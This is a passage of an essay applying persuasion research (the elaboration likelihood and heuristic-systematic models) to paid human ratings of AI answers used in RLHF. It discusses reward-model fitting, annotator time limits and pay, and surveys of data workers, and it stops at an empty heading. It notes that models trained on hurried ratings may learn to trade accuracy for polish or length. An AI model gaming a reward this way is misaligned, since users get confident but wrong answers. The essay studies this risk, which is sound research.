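# Time pressure and surface cues in paid ratings of AI answers: what dual-process theories of persuasion predict

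## How paid ratings of AI answers are used, and why persuasion research may apply

Preference annotation is paid work in which people, called annotators, compare or score an AI system's answers so that a company can use their judgements to train or test it. Developers turned to it because nobody could define a good answer in a form that a computer can optimise. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, a designer usually sets a numerical reward in advance. If the reward is badly designed, the program collects it without doing the job. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present human judgement as a way round this problem, because the program learns its goal from the results people choose. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds the practical reason that telling a good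 answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Because annotators can see at a glance which answer looks better, they may choose one without weighing what either claims. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people judge a text when they lack the time or desire to read it closely. A chatbot's answer has claims, reasons and a tone, much like the texts in those studies, so the comparison is worth trying.

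### One task, from prompt to training

Suppose a user asks an AI system, "My landlord is selling the flat. Does my lease end?" and the system produces two answers. Answer A says in three sentences that the lease usually doesn't end, though it depends on the country and on what the contract says about a sale. Answer B reaches the same conclusion in a firm tone with six numbered points, one of which misstates the law. The annotator sees both answers, along with the client's instructions, and marks which is better.

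Annotators usually record their preference on a scale. Lambert describes a five-step scale, from a strong preference for A through a tie to a strong preference for B, and an eight-step scale with no tie option, which Anthropic used in its early work on Claude. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to "A won" or "B won" before training. A choice made in ten seconds can therefore produce the same data point as one made after long deliberation. The winning answer can also be wrong, because it only has to be preferred to the other one. If both answers misstate the law, one of them is still recorded as the winner.

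In the simplest version of what follows, which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out, the developers first combine the votes if several annotators judged the same pair, for instance by majority. Then they train a reward model. This is a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number, its estimate of how well annotators would like that answer. The usual way to fit it ties the gap between two scores to the chance that one answer beats the other:

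P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Here r is the reward model's score. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices will score the longer one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, for its length alone.

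The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators don't have to read these new answers, so whatever the reward model has learned from their past choices, sensible or not, applies to all of them. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation, but this still depends on the annotators' choices.

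Developers usually repeat the cycle. According to Lambert, the most useful comparisons involve answers from the model in training or a close relative of it, so annotators in later batches rate answers from a model that earlier batches have already shaped. Meta collected the ratings for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

### What human comparisons still do in 2026

In 2022, paid ratings supplied most of the training signal. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned first from answers that people wrote and then from a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how the recipe has changed since. By 2024, open recipes had added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of learning central to its R1 model, and in 2026 several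 developers train a set of specialist models and merge them into one.

Automatic checking works for mathematics and code, where software can compare an answer with a known solution or run a program, but it doesn't help with the tone of a condolence letter. According to the RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's text, the training stage that uses preferences is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Human comparisons are therefore still used where it is hardest to separate how an answer looks from how good it is.

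Even there, language models do some of the ranking. This method, called AI feedback, costs much less than human annotation, and Coyne reports that early studies found its results about as good or better on benchmarks. Lambert says the mix of human and AI feedback used for the newest models is not public. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training text, but preferences can come from people or models, so the human share can't be determined from that entry.

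The other rival to ratings is the rubric, a written list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an October report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, says AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write such criteria. It attributes this spending to a growing fear in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. That is a journalist's summary of a mood, and it doesn't show that the ratings were at fault. Rating work continues alongside rubric writing. One freelancer in the report spent two days writing model answers and criteria, lost the project without warning, and soon afterwards was judging chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions.

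Rubrics do not eliminate comparisons either, because researchers use comparisons to teach models to write rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that earns a reward when its rubric ranks human annotators' preferred report above the one they rejected. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses preference pairs to train both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it.

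There is a good economic reason to keep using comparisons, which can give better results than rubric scores in less time. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI-generated work on 30 legal tasks, collecting both rubric scores and choices between two versions for every task. The researchers had built three levels of quality into the work, so they knew the intended order. The comparisons recovered it far better (a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for rubrics) in less than half the time. However, experienced lawyers judging legal documents are a best case, and the quality gaps were artificial. The researchers also warn that annotators who agree with one another may have converged on surface cues only loosely connected with quality, which bears directly on persuasion.

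The clearest current account of this work is of OpenAI's Project Lily. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to report in September that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve the company's models. According to Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI qui lisent vos conversations sur ChatGPT*, a reviewer summarises what the user wanted in one sentence, compares four answers, notes at least three points on which they meet or miss the intended behaviour, scores each answer from 1 to 7 and gives written reasons. Anthropic confirmed that it uses similar human review. Developers can easily turn such scores into comparisons, for example by pairing an answer that got a 6 with one that got a 3. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that the project employs hundreds of reviewers, while Clubic reports about a hundred. Other OpenAI projects are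 much larger, and some can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

Some of the resulting judgements come from chatbots. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several contractors lost their jobs for handing the work to a chatbot.

Outside the large companies, developers mostly reuse old judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a reward model released by others for RLHF, without new paid annotation. *RRC* (2026) trains its reward models on HelpSteer3, a public set with 40,500 labelled examples. Annotators' habits can therefore end up in models built long after the annotators made their choices.

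### Persuasion, and two theories of it

In psychology, persuasion is a change in someone's attitude caused by a message. An attitude is how favourably a person regards something, such as a policy, a product or a claim. The message is the text or speech that makes the case, and the source is whoever the audience thinks is making it. A cue is any feature that can sway a judgement without the audience weighing the content. In the lease example, answer B's firm tone and numbering are cues, while the truth of its six points is content. Source cues, such as a professor's title, are weaker here than in most persuasion studies, because both answers come from an AI system and the annotator often can't tell one model from another. The remaining source cue is how expert an answer sounds.

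In the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in full in 1986, persuasion depends on how much a person thinks about the message. They call this thinking "elaboration" and treat it as a continuum. Near the high end, on the central route, people examine the arguments and are persuaded by strong ones but not weak ones. Near the low end, on the peripheral route, they rely on cues. How much people think depends on their motivation, such as whether the matter affects them, and on their ability, which includes knowledge, freedom from distraction and time. As either falls, cues influence them relatively more and arguments less. The same feature can also have different effects at different levels of elaboration. For example, an expert's endorsement may be a shortcut for one reader and a reason to read more closely for another.

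Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model (HSM), from 1980, covers much of the same ground but explains the shortcut differently. In systematic processing, readers carefully weigh what a message says. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule learned from experience, such as "experts can be trusted" or "if most people agree, it is probably right". The rule has to be in memory, come to mind and seem to fit the case. Both kinds of processing can happen at once, so a rule may add to careful reading or bias it, and readers stop when they feel sure enough. The HSM is useful for studying annotation because it treats the shortcut as a specific rule, so researchers could test whether raters use one such as "longer answers are more thorough".

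### The argument

Put together, the theories and the working conditions suggest the following.

1. Readers who are short of time or motivation rely more on cues. *How two theories say readers decide how carefully to read* gives the reasoning, and the experiments are in *What time limits and distraction do in persuasion and judgement experiments*.
2. Many annotators are short of time or motivation. A worker in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that slashed the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns. For the wider evidence, see *Time limits, pay and targets in annotation work*.
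3. AI answers to the same prompt differ in the cues that such readers use. See *Confident, expert-sounding and agreeable answers* and *Longer answers with more arguments*.
4. So the ratings reward cues more than careful judgement of the same answers would. Put more exactly, the cue weight is higher, meaning that a difference in a cue, with quality held fixed, shifts the chance of winning by more. The direct evidence is in *What studies of annotators show about speed and judgement*.
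5. Training passes this on to the model. See *From hurried ratings to the behaviour of a trained model*.

The fourth step does not clearly follow from the first three, partly because careless annotators may not rely on surface cues. A contractor quoted by IBTimes Australia, with experience at several firms, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Random choices make the ratings less accurate without biasing them towards longer answers. If a fifth of all choices were coin flips, the 60% preference for longer answers in the earlier example would drop to 58%, and the score lead from about 0.4 to about 0.3. Score differences that reflect real quality would shrink in much the same way.

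Clients can also make a cue count against an answer. Project Lily's reviewers work towards a ChatGPT that flatters less, uses fewer emojis and writes with more restraint. Emojis are quick to spot, so hurry might well make reviewers on that project penalise them more. The argument depends on hurry increasing reliance on cues, but predicting whether a given cue will raise or lower ratings requires knowing the instructions.

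Some cues are reasonable guides to quality. If longer answers were better most of the time, a hurried annotator who favoured them would often agree with a careful one, and the harm would be limited to cases where the longer answer was not better.

### A rating is not an attitude

The two fields differ mainly in what they measure. Persuasion studies measure attitude change, or how far people move towards the position a message argues for, while paid ratings record which answer an annotator judges better. In the lease example, both answers say that the lease probably survives the sale, so both might leave the annotator with the same view of the law, but she still has to pick one. She can also prefer an answer whose conclusion she rejects, because it is clearer or states what is uncertain. A finding that numbered points make readers agree with a message therefore does not, by itself, show that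 answers with numbered points win comparisons.

An annotator may not be reporting her own opinion. Coyne distinguishes cases in which annotators extend the designers' judgement to new examples from cases in which they supply independent evidence or exercise some authority of their own. InstructGPT's developers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. Anthropic's early team let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. An annotator who is extending the designers' judgement might like answer A but choose B because she thinks the client wants structure. She is then using a shortcut to guess the client's taste, and has not been persuaded that B is better. Coyne thinks most instructions leave annotators unsure which of these jobs they are doing.

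Some well-known predictions don't apply to paid ratings. For example, both theories predict that attitudes based on cues don't last as long as attitudes based on thought. But developers record an annotator's choice when she makes it, so the reward model trains on that choice even if she later changes her mind.

Persuasion research studies attitudes, and a rater who prefers one AI answer to another is expressing a more favourable attitude to it. The most relevant persuasion experiments are therefore those that asked people to judge the quality of a message or the strength of its arguments, ideally alongside a second message. To apply experiments that measured only agreement with a message's conclusion, we must also assume that readers rate highly what convinces them.

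## How two theories say readers decide how carefully to read

By the 1970s, psychologists had run many experiments on persuasion, with conflicting results. Almost every feature they tested made messages more persuasive in some studies, made no difference in others and backfired in the rest. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, give the example of expertise. Some studies found that people agreed more with an expert, others found no effect, and some found the reverse. The ELM and the HSM explain these conflicts in much the same way, by proposing that a feature's effect depends on how much thought the reader gives the message. An expert's name may persuade a reader who skims but hardly affect one who checks the reasoning.

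### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" mostly to mean relating a message's claims to what one already knows. They imagine the US Treasury Secretary proposing a tax reform. One listener goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and recalculates his own taxes under the new rules. Another backs the plan because she trusts the Secretary, or rejects it because she opposes all tax increases. Most people fall somewhere in between.

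Elaboration isn't the same as effort, so it is hard to measure by time spent. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, and relates each option to what he remembers of the subject. The other doesn't know the material, or doesn't care, and uses rules about exams. He might reject the first option because it is seldom right, or try "b" because he has already marked "c" twice. He may think quite hard about these rules, but he isn't thinking about the subject, so he is on the peripheral route. An annotator who spends a full minute working out which answer the client would like is in a similar position. She may take as long as a careful reader without considering the law on leases at all.

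To read carefully, a reader needs both motivation and ability. Motivation depends on personal relevance, on whether the reader is personally responsible for the judgement, and on whether she enjoys thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ability depends partly on how clear the text is.

The sixth of the model's seven postulates is that as motivation or ability falls, "peripheral cues become relatively more important determinants of persuasion". The word "relatively" leaves two possibilities open. Hurried readers might respond more strongly to a cue than careful readers do, or they might respond to it just as much but take in less of the content.

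Suppose careful annotators choose the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time and, when two answers are equally accurate, choose the more polished one 55% of the time. Hurried annotators choose the more accurate answer only 60% of the time, but still choose the more polished of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time. Polish has the same cue weight in both groups. But a reward model fitted to the careful choices would give accuracy a lead of about 1.4 points and polish about 0.2, a seventh as much. A reward model fitted to the hurried choices would give accuracy about 0.4 and polish 0.2, half as much, so an AI trained on it would give up accuracy for polish far more readily. Hurried ratings could therefore distort training even if hurry never raised the cue weight. The claim that hurry does raise it needs evidence beyond this postulate.

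O'Keefe warns against a similar misreading in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*. Neither theory implies that good arguments have no effect on a reader who skims, or that credibility has none on a reader who thinks hard. As readers think harder, arguments gradually matter more and credibility matters less.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, list several explanations that Petty proposed in 1994 for why a cue has less influence on people who think more. Careful readers may have been thinking about the arguments and no longer have the cue in mind when they give their opinion. The arguments may outweigh the cue. Or careful readers may remember the cue and decide that it is irrelevant. Which explanation is right matters for annotation. In a typical experiment, participants learn who wrote a message and then read it, so they may no longer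 be thinking about the author when they give their opinion. An annotator can still see the length and layout of both answers when she chooses. If cues lose influence only because readers stop thinking about them, extra reading time would weaken them less in annotation than in the laboratory.

### One feature, several roles

According to Petty and Cacioppo, the same feature can act as a cue, count as an argument, bias the reader's thinking or change how much thinking she does. The numbered points in answer B of the lease example could play any of these roles. They may act as a cue by making the answer look thorough to an annotator who skims. If the user had asked for a checklist, the numbering would be a real merit and so an argument in the answer's favour. It might bias a reader who is thinking hard, if she takes the tidy layout as a sign of competence and then reads a vague point generously.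 It might also make an undecided reader look more closely, because separate points are easy to check.

Researchers can tell some of these roles apart by varying the quality of the content. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1983 experiment in which a socially attractive source led people to examine arguments more carefully. The source increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak. A source that acted only as a cue would have increased agreement in both cases. The same test would work on AI answers. If numbering raised the ratings of good answers and lowered those of bad ones, it would be leading annotators to read more carefully. If it raised both equally, annotators would be relying on the numbering instead of reading carefully.

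Whether information serves as an argument or a cue also depends on what the reader is trying to judge. In the ELM, an argument is any information that helps a person evaluate something by the qualities that matter most to them. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy. For a smoker over fifty who worries about health, the list may contain the arguments. For a teenage smoker who wants to look tough, the mountains are the argument. For a teenager who doesn't smoke, the list may work as a cue because it seems to give so many reasons.

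A 1985 study by Snyder and DeBono, which Petty and Cacioppo cite, found that people who care a lot about the impression they make were willing to pay more for products advertised through images, while people who care less about it would pay more when the advertisements listed the product's qualities. Petty and Cacioppo place both groups on the central route.

In paid annotation, the client's instructions largely determine what annotators should judge. If annotators are told to favor answers that a user can scan quickly, one who rewards numbered points is following instructions. A high win rate for structured answers is therefore weak evidence of careless reading unless the researcher knows what the instructions were.

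### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain Chaiken's model through two principles, which Chaiken, Liberman and Eagly developed in 1989. Under the least effort principle, people prefer the easier way of reaching a judgement, all else being equal. Under the sufficiency principle, they will still put in more effort to become as sure as they want to be. That desired level of confidence is called the sufficiency threshold. A reader whose confidence is below the threshold tries rules of thumb first, and reads carefully only if they don't make her confident enough. She continues until she reaches the threshold or no longer has the capacity to go on.

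Suppose an annotator comparing the two lease answers starts out 50% confident that B is better. She notices B's firm tone and six points, and because she has learned that answers like that tend to be good, her confidence rises to 75%. If she only wants to be 70% sure, she marks B without checking any of its points.

A colleague who wants to be 90% sure is only 75% sure after noticing the same things, so she starts checking B's claims. Suppose each claim she finds correct adds 4 percentage points. She reaches 87% after three claims and 91% after the fourth, then stops. If the fifth claim misstates the law, she marks B too, despite having read with some care. If the second claim does, her confidence in B drops further below 90% and she reads on.

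Now suppose checking a point takes 30 seconds and the task allows 90 seconds for checking. She checks three points, reaches 87% and runs out of time. She has to choose, so she marks B with less confidence than she wanted.

These three judgements would look identical in the training data. The theory is also hard to test by observation alone. Observers can't see how much confidence a cue gives a reader or how much confidence she wants, so they can explain nearly any amount of reading afterwards by picking suitable values. An experimenter can test the theory by deliberately changing one of the two.

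Researchers can get people to read more carefully by making a judgement more important, which raises desired confidence, or by giving them a reason to doubt their first impression, which lowers actual confidence. Maheswaran and Chaiken did both in an experiment published in 1991. People who thought their task was important processed the message carefully whether or not it fitted their expectations, while those who thought it was unimportant did so only when it didn't fit. So even an annotator with little interest in the work might slow down if a polished answer contained something plainly odd. She is more likely to miss errors that fit the polished impression.

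### Where the rules of thumb come from

Experts tend to be right, so people learn to associate expertise with being correct and apply that association to the next expert they meet. Chaiken and Ledgerwood also list the rule "argument length equals argument strength". People may apply such rules deliberately or without noticing.

O'Keefe argues that trusting a specialist on a question you won't examine in detail can be reasonable, because nobody can master every subject.

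The rule about length may deserve less trust when the texts are AI answers. Annotators learned their rules largely from texts that people wrote. A person generally has to know something about leases to write six specific points about them, and writing them takes effort. A language model can produce six points as easily as one, whether or not they are true. The rule might still be right more often than not, but its success with human writing doesn't establish that, and annotators who rarely find out which answer was correct have little chance to revise the rule.

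Chaiken and her colleagues added two motives to the HSM besides wanting to be right: defending an opinion one already holds and making a good impression on others. In a 1996 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, participants expected to discuss a social issue with a partner whose view they knew. Some had first read stories meant to make them think about getting along with people, and others had read stories about finding out what is true. The first group's stated opinions were much closer to the partner's. Yet both groups listed the same number of thoughts about the issue, so the first group hadn't read less carefully. Longer time limits may therefore not remove every bias in ratings, because an annotator who mainly wants to match her reviewer may use the extra time to do that better.

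### How careful reading and rules of thumb combine

Petty and Cacioppo emphasise a trade-off between relying on cues and thinking carefully. Chaiken and her colleagues say readers can do both at once, and describe three ways the two can combine.

- **Additivity.** The rule and the content point the same way, and each contributes to the judgement. An annotator checks answer B, finds it sound and likes it a little more still because it looks thorough.
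- **Attenuation.** Careful reading turns up something that contradicts the rule and reduces or removes its influence. The annotator finds the misstated law, and the firm tone no longer helps B.
- **Bias.** The rule affects how the reader interprets the content. One of B's points could be read as correct or as misleading, and because the answer sounds expert, the annotator takes it as correct.

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) looked for all three in one experiment, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe. Participants read about a fictional telephone answering machine, the "XT-100". To vary motivation, the researchers told some participants that they were on a small list of respondents, that their input would carry a lot of weight and that the machine would go on sale in their area. They told others that they were part of a large group, that individual opinions were unimportant and that the machine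 would be sold elsewhere. The description came either from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. It contained strong arguments, weak arguments or an ambiguous mixture, which made twelve combinations in all. Participants then rated the machine and listed the thoughts they had while reading.

Participants who believed their opinions were unimportant liked the machine more when the description came from *Consumer Reports*, and the quality of the arguments made no difference. The source seems to have affected them directly, since the thoughts they listed didn't account for its influence.

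Among participants who believed their opinions mattered, the source's effect depended on the arguments. When strong arguments came from Kmart or weak ones from *Consumer Reports*, only the arguments affected attitudes (attenuation). When source and arguments agreed, both affected attitudes (additivity). When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced what participants thought about the machine, favourably for *Consumer Reports* and unfavourably for Kmart, even though they were thinking hard. It also affected their attitudes directly.

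The low-importance instructions resemble an annotator's situation fairly closely. She is one of many, and if the developer settles each pair by majority vote, her choice may not affect the result. Participants in that group based their ratings on the source and ignored the content. The source did not affect motivated participants when the arguments clearly contradicted it, so this is also evidence that low motivation can increase a cue's influence in absolute terms. The ELM leaves that open because it says only that cues become "relatively" more important. But the cue was a named publication, and annotators seldom know an answer's source. The experiment also measured how much people liked a product, not how well they thought someone had written about it.

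The result for ambiguous arguments may be the most important one for AI training. Two answers from the same model or closely related models will often be similar in quality. An annotator who compares them carefully may find only debatable differences, and a surface cue can then influence how she interprets them. More time and better pay might not help her, but an independent check on the disputed point would.

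Researchers still disagree about how common each result is. Kruglanski and Thompson note that Chaiken, Liberman and Eagly admitted in 1989 that the research overwhelmingly showed attenuation, meaning that when people were able and willing to read carefully, strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones and cues had no significant effect. Chaiken and her colleagues blamed the usual design, which crosses strong and weak arguments with an expert and a non-expert source. In two of the four combinations, the source and the arguments contradict each other, which makes the design poorly suited to detecting additivity. They recommended adding a comparison group with no cue. A study of annotators could do the same by including plain versions of the answers.

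### The reader who can't and the reader who doesn't care

Suppose one annotator has plenty of time but no interest in the task, and another is conscientious but has 90 seconds. Petty and Cacioppo predict that both will rely on cues. The first will think little about the arguments, so any influence on her will come from cues or simple inferences. The second will want to weigh the arguments and will think about them as much as time allows, but may have to fall back on shortcuts. To change their ratings, the client has to make the first annotator care about the task and give the second more time.

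The HSM predicts that the two annotators will behave differently. The uninterested annotator has a low threshold, and a cue is enough to get her past it. She should stop early, feeling about as sure as she wants to, and doubling the time limit should change nothing. The conscientious annotator has a high threshold that she can't reach, so she should use all the time she has and finish less sure than she would like. That gives her more reason to choose a tie or "slightly better" if the interface offers those options. Companies that record response times and ask for confidence ratings could look for these patterns, though a person who doesn't care about the comparison may not care about the confidence rating either.

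The two theories differ on what happens when the client raises the stakes without adding time, for example by threatening to remove annotators who make mistakes. Under the ELM's trade-off, extra motivation should produce whatever additional thinking is possible, so cues should matter relatively less or, at worst, as much as before. In the HSM, extra motivation can also make people search harder for usable cues and bring the relevant rules to mind. Consistent with this, Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1988 study by Sorrentino and colleagues in which, among people with a strong preference for certainty, a source's expertise had more influence when the topic was personally relevant. If the same is true of annotators, pressure to be accurate under a tight time limit could increase the cue weight.

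Conscientious readers may at least choose better cues. In a 1998 experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood summarise, Darke and colleagues told students that 80% of their fellow students either supported or opposed a new comprehensive exam, and gave no arguments. Some students believed the exam would start the following year and affect them, while others believed it would start in ten years. The majority opinion influenced both groups, but only the students who expected to take the exam gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 students than to a poll of ten.

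Having no arguments to read is an extreme version of having no time to read them, so the experiment gives some idea of what a conscientious but hurried annotator might do. She might distrust a confident tone and look for a named statute. But the students who cared also came up with thoughts that supported the majority's side, and these thoughts then shaped their attitudes. A reviewer on a project such as OpenAI's Project Lily, who has to justify her scores in writing, could likewise produce sensible reasons for a preference that began with a cue. Her written reasons would be evidence that she thought about the answer, but they couldn't show whether she formed the preference before or after she thought of them.

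Ability also depends on knowledge, not just time. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, proposed that analyzing a message carefully requires both the will to do it and knowledge to compare the message with. An annotator who has never studied tenancy law could spend an hour on answer B without seeing that one point is wrong. Unless she used the hour to look up the law, she might make the same choice under a tight time limit, for much the same reason.

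### One process or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson doubt that there are two kinds of processing. In their "unimodel", cues and arguments are both evidence, and people use both by the same if-then reasoning. They imagine an environmental specialist, Dr Smith, who says that governments should ban freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One reader believes that anything harmful to the ozone layer should be banned, accepts that freon harms it, and agrees. Another believes that experts' opinions are valid, notes that Dr Smith is an expert, and agrees. Most psychologists would say that the first reader used the central route and the second the peripheral one. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that both drew a conclusion from a general belief and a particular fact, and that the difference between them matters little.

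They accept that hurried or unmotivated people rely on easier information, but they attribute this to the information being short, simple or prominent. An argument can have those properties as well as a cue. A reader with little capacity will take in simple evidence of either kind, and a long or complicated cue should lose its influence on that reader just as a long argument does.

The unimodel predicts something different for the lease example. Answer A makes its case in three sentences, so a hurried annotator could well take it in and choose A on its content. On the usual reading of the other two theories, she would go by how each answer looks. An experiment could test these predictions by giving hurried annotators answers whose main reason is short and obvious, alongside answers whose signs of expertise take some work to notice, such as a consistent use of technical terms. If the unimodel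 is right, annotation under time pressure would favour simplicity more than surface polish, and a simple answer is sometimes what a user wants.

*The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion* (Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin, 2004) also makes cues and arguments harder to tell apart. In its experiment, 97 psychology students at the University of Basel read an invented magazine article arguing for a change to the rules of their degree. The article's supposed author was either a psychology student close to finishing his master's degree or a younger chemistry student, and its arguments were either strong or weak. On a scale from −4 to +4, students rated the change an average of 1.86 after reading strong arguments and 0.24 after reading weak ones. The description of the author had no detectable effect on this rating. This is the standard result for careful readers, and psychologists have usually concluded from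 it that such readers stop using the rule that experts can be trusted.

But the strong arguments also made the author seem more expert, and did so more clearly than the description of him did. This impression accounted for part of the arguments' effect on attitudes. These students may have judged the author's expertise from the text and then trusted him accordingly. The tendency was stronger among students who thought they knew little about the rules. Annotators have no author's biography, so they can apply the rule of trusting experts only by inferring expertise from the text, and they have most reason to do so on unfamiliar subjects.

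### What makes an argument strong?

Petty and Cacioppo tested their model with strong and weak arguments, and critics object to how they told the two apart. A message counts as strong if people who are asked to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and as weak if they have mostly unfavourable ones. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) quotes O'Keefe's 1990 complaint that this makes the main finding, that strong arguments persuade people who think hard, true by definition. A researcher who failed to find this effect would conclude that the arguments weren't strong enough or that the participants weren't thinking hard enough, and neither conclusion would count against the theory.

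The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the whole theory, because the definition concerns people who are thinking about the message. An experiment can still test whether the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments shrinks when people aren't thinking about the message, and whether cues then become the main influence. For this to work, the researcher has to check the arguments and the participants' attention separately, before looking at the result. A failed replication is hard to interpret without those checks.

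The 2002 study also tested whether the strong arguments are better by some standard other than their persuasive effect. Petty and Cacioppo's standard material contains 18 arguments for making university students pass a final comprehensive exam, nine strong and nine weak. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, asked a published set of critical questions about each argument, such as whether another explanation for the evidence was plausible. For the strong arguments, 89.7% of the answers were favourable and 3.1% unfavourable. For the weak ones, 71.4% were favourable and 25.3% unfavourable. There were only two judges, but the wide gap suggests that Petty and Cacioppo's careful readers were responding to real differences in argument quality.

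Studies of annotators are open to the same objection. If the "better" answer is just the one that annotators with plenty of time preferred, agreement with it is not evidence of its quality. Measuring how much weight annotators give to cues requires an independent standard, such as the quality levels that Yang and colleagues built into their legal documents.

The judges' analysis also conflicted with an earlier study. In 1988, Areni and Lutz had asked ordinary participants to rate how likely the exam was to have the claimed effect and how desirable that effect would be, using the same material. The participants saw a difference between strong and weak arguments only in desirability, while the judges found weaknesses in both likelihood and desirability. According to the 2002 study, the participants missed real flaws in the reasoning but easily noticed when the claimed effect was unattractive,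 such as more anxiety for students. An annotator might likewise mark answer B down for giving the tenant unwelcome advice but miss a step in its legal reasoning that didn't follow.

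## Time limits, pay and targets in annotation work

An annotator who misses an error in an answer's legal reasoning may not know enough law, or may have run out of time. Most public evidence about annotators' time limits and pay comes from workers, through unions, campaign groups and journalists. Some also comes from leaked instructions and a few lawsuits.

### How a target works

A developer such as Google usually buys annotation from a contractor, which hires the workers and sets their pay and deadlines. The fullest account of how US contractors manage workers' time is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Many workers in the study have an average estimated time (AET) for each task. A timer runs while they work, and the contractor compares their times with this target.

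Annotators worry about their colleagues' speed as well as the AET. One worker on Google projects called the AET "the almighty driver" and described not knowing whether colleagues under the same pressure were faster. With layoffs under way, being slower than the others seemed dangerous. Another recalled a manager telling staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". Workers in that position have reason to aim well below the AET.

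Overruns can also cost them money. A Telus worker said that the company pays for only five minutes if a video review with a five-minute limit takes ten. Some rules are harsher on Outlier, a platform owned by the contractor Scale AI. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 people who work for Outlier and its competitors. It reports that when time runs out, an Outlier worker can abandon the task and stop earning, or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, a worker who doesn't finish within the extra time gets nothing for the task. One US worker spent two hours on a document, fixed one of the two problems that the software had flagged, couldn't find the other, and faced losing all the pay.

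These rules create different incentives. Suppose an annotator earns $15 an hour, the median in the union's survey. If her pay stops at five minutes, she gets $1.25 for the task, and each extra minute lowers her hourly rate, which falls to $7.50 if she takes ten minutes. Now suppose her task expires without pay after an hour. At 58 minutes she doubts one claim, and checking it would take three minutes. She earns $15 if she submits a guess and nothing if she checks. She has good reason to guess, and next time she'll probably try to finish early.

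Contractors check quality as well as speed. One Telus worker said the company rates workers every week using quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected 97% accuracy after almost no training. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, contractors often use automated systems to flag workers who miss a target, and may suspend those workers until they pass another test.

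### How common the pressure is

The union and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet AETs, and more than half of that group, or at least a third of the whole sample, said the targets were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so every week. It is unclear from the published figures whether these last two percentages cover all respondents or only those with AETs.

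The survey also found that contractors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended.

These percentages don't describe preference annotators in general. The union tested the questions on its own members and then circulated the survey on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints had more reason to respond. The union also has an interest in the findings. The respondents included content moderators and writers as well as people who rate AI answers, and the results don't separate them. Nobody checked whether the rushed work was less accurate. The interviews are more useful because they show how the rules work, though they can't establish how many annotators face them.

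Skipping could also affect the data in a way that the survey couldn't measure. Annotators who want to be sure are the most likely to skip a comparison they can't finish properly. If they pass it to a specialist with more time, the rating should improve. But if the task simply returns to the queue, it may go to someone who is content to choose quickly. The least careful annotators would then rate a disproportionate share of the longest and hardest comparisons.

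### Reports from 2023 to 2026

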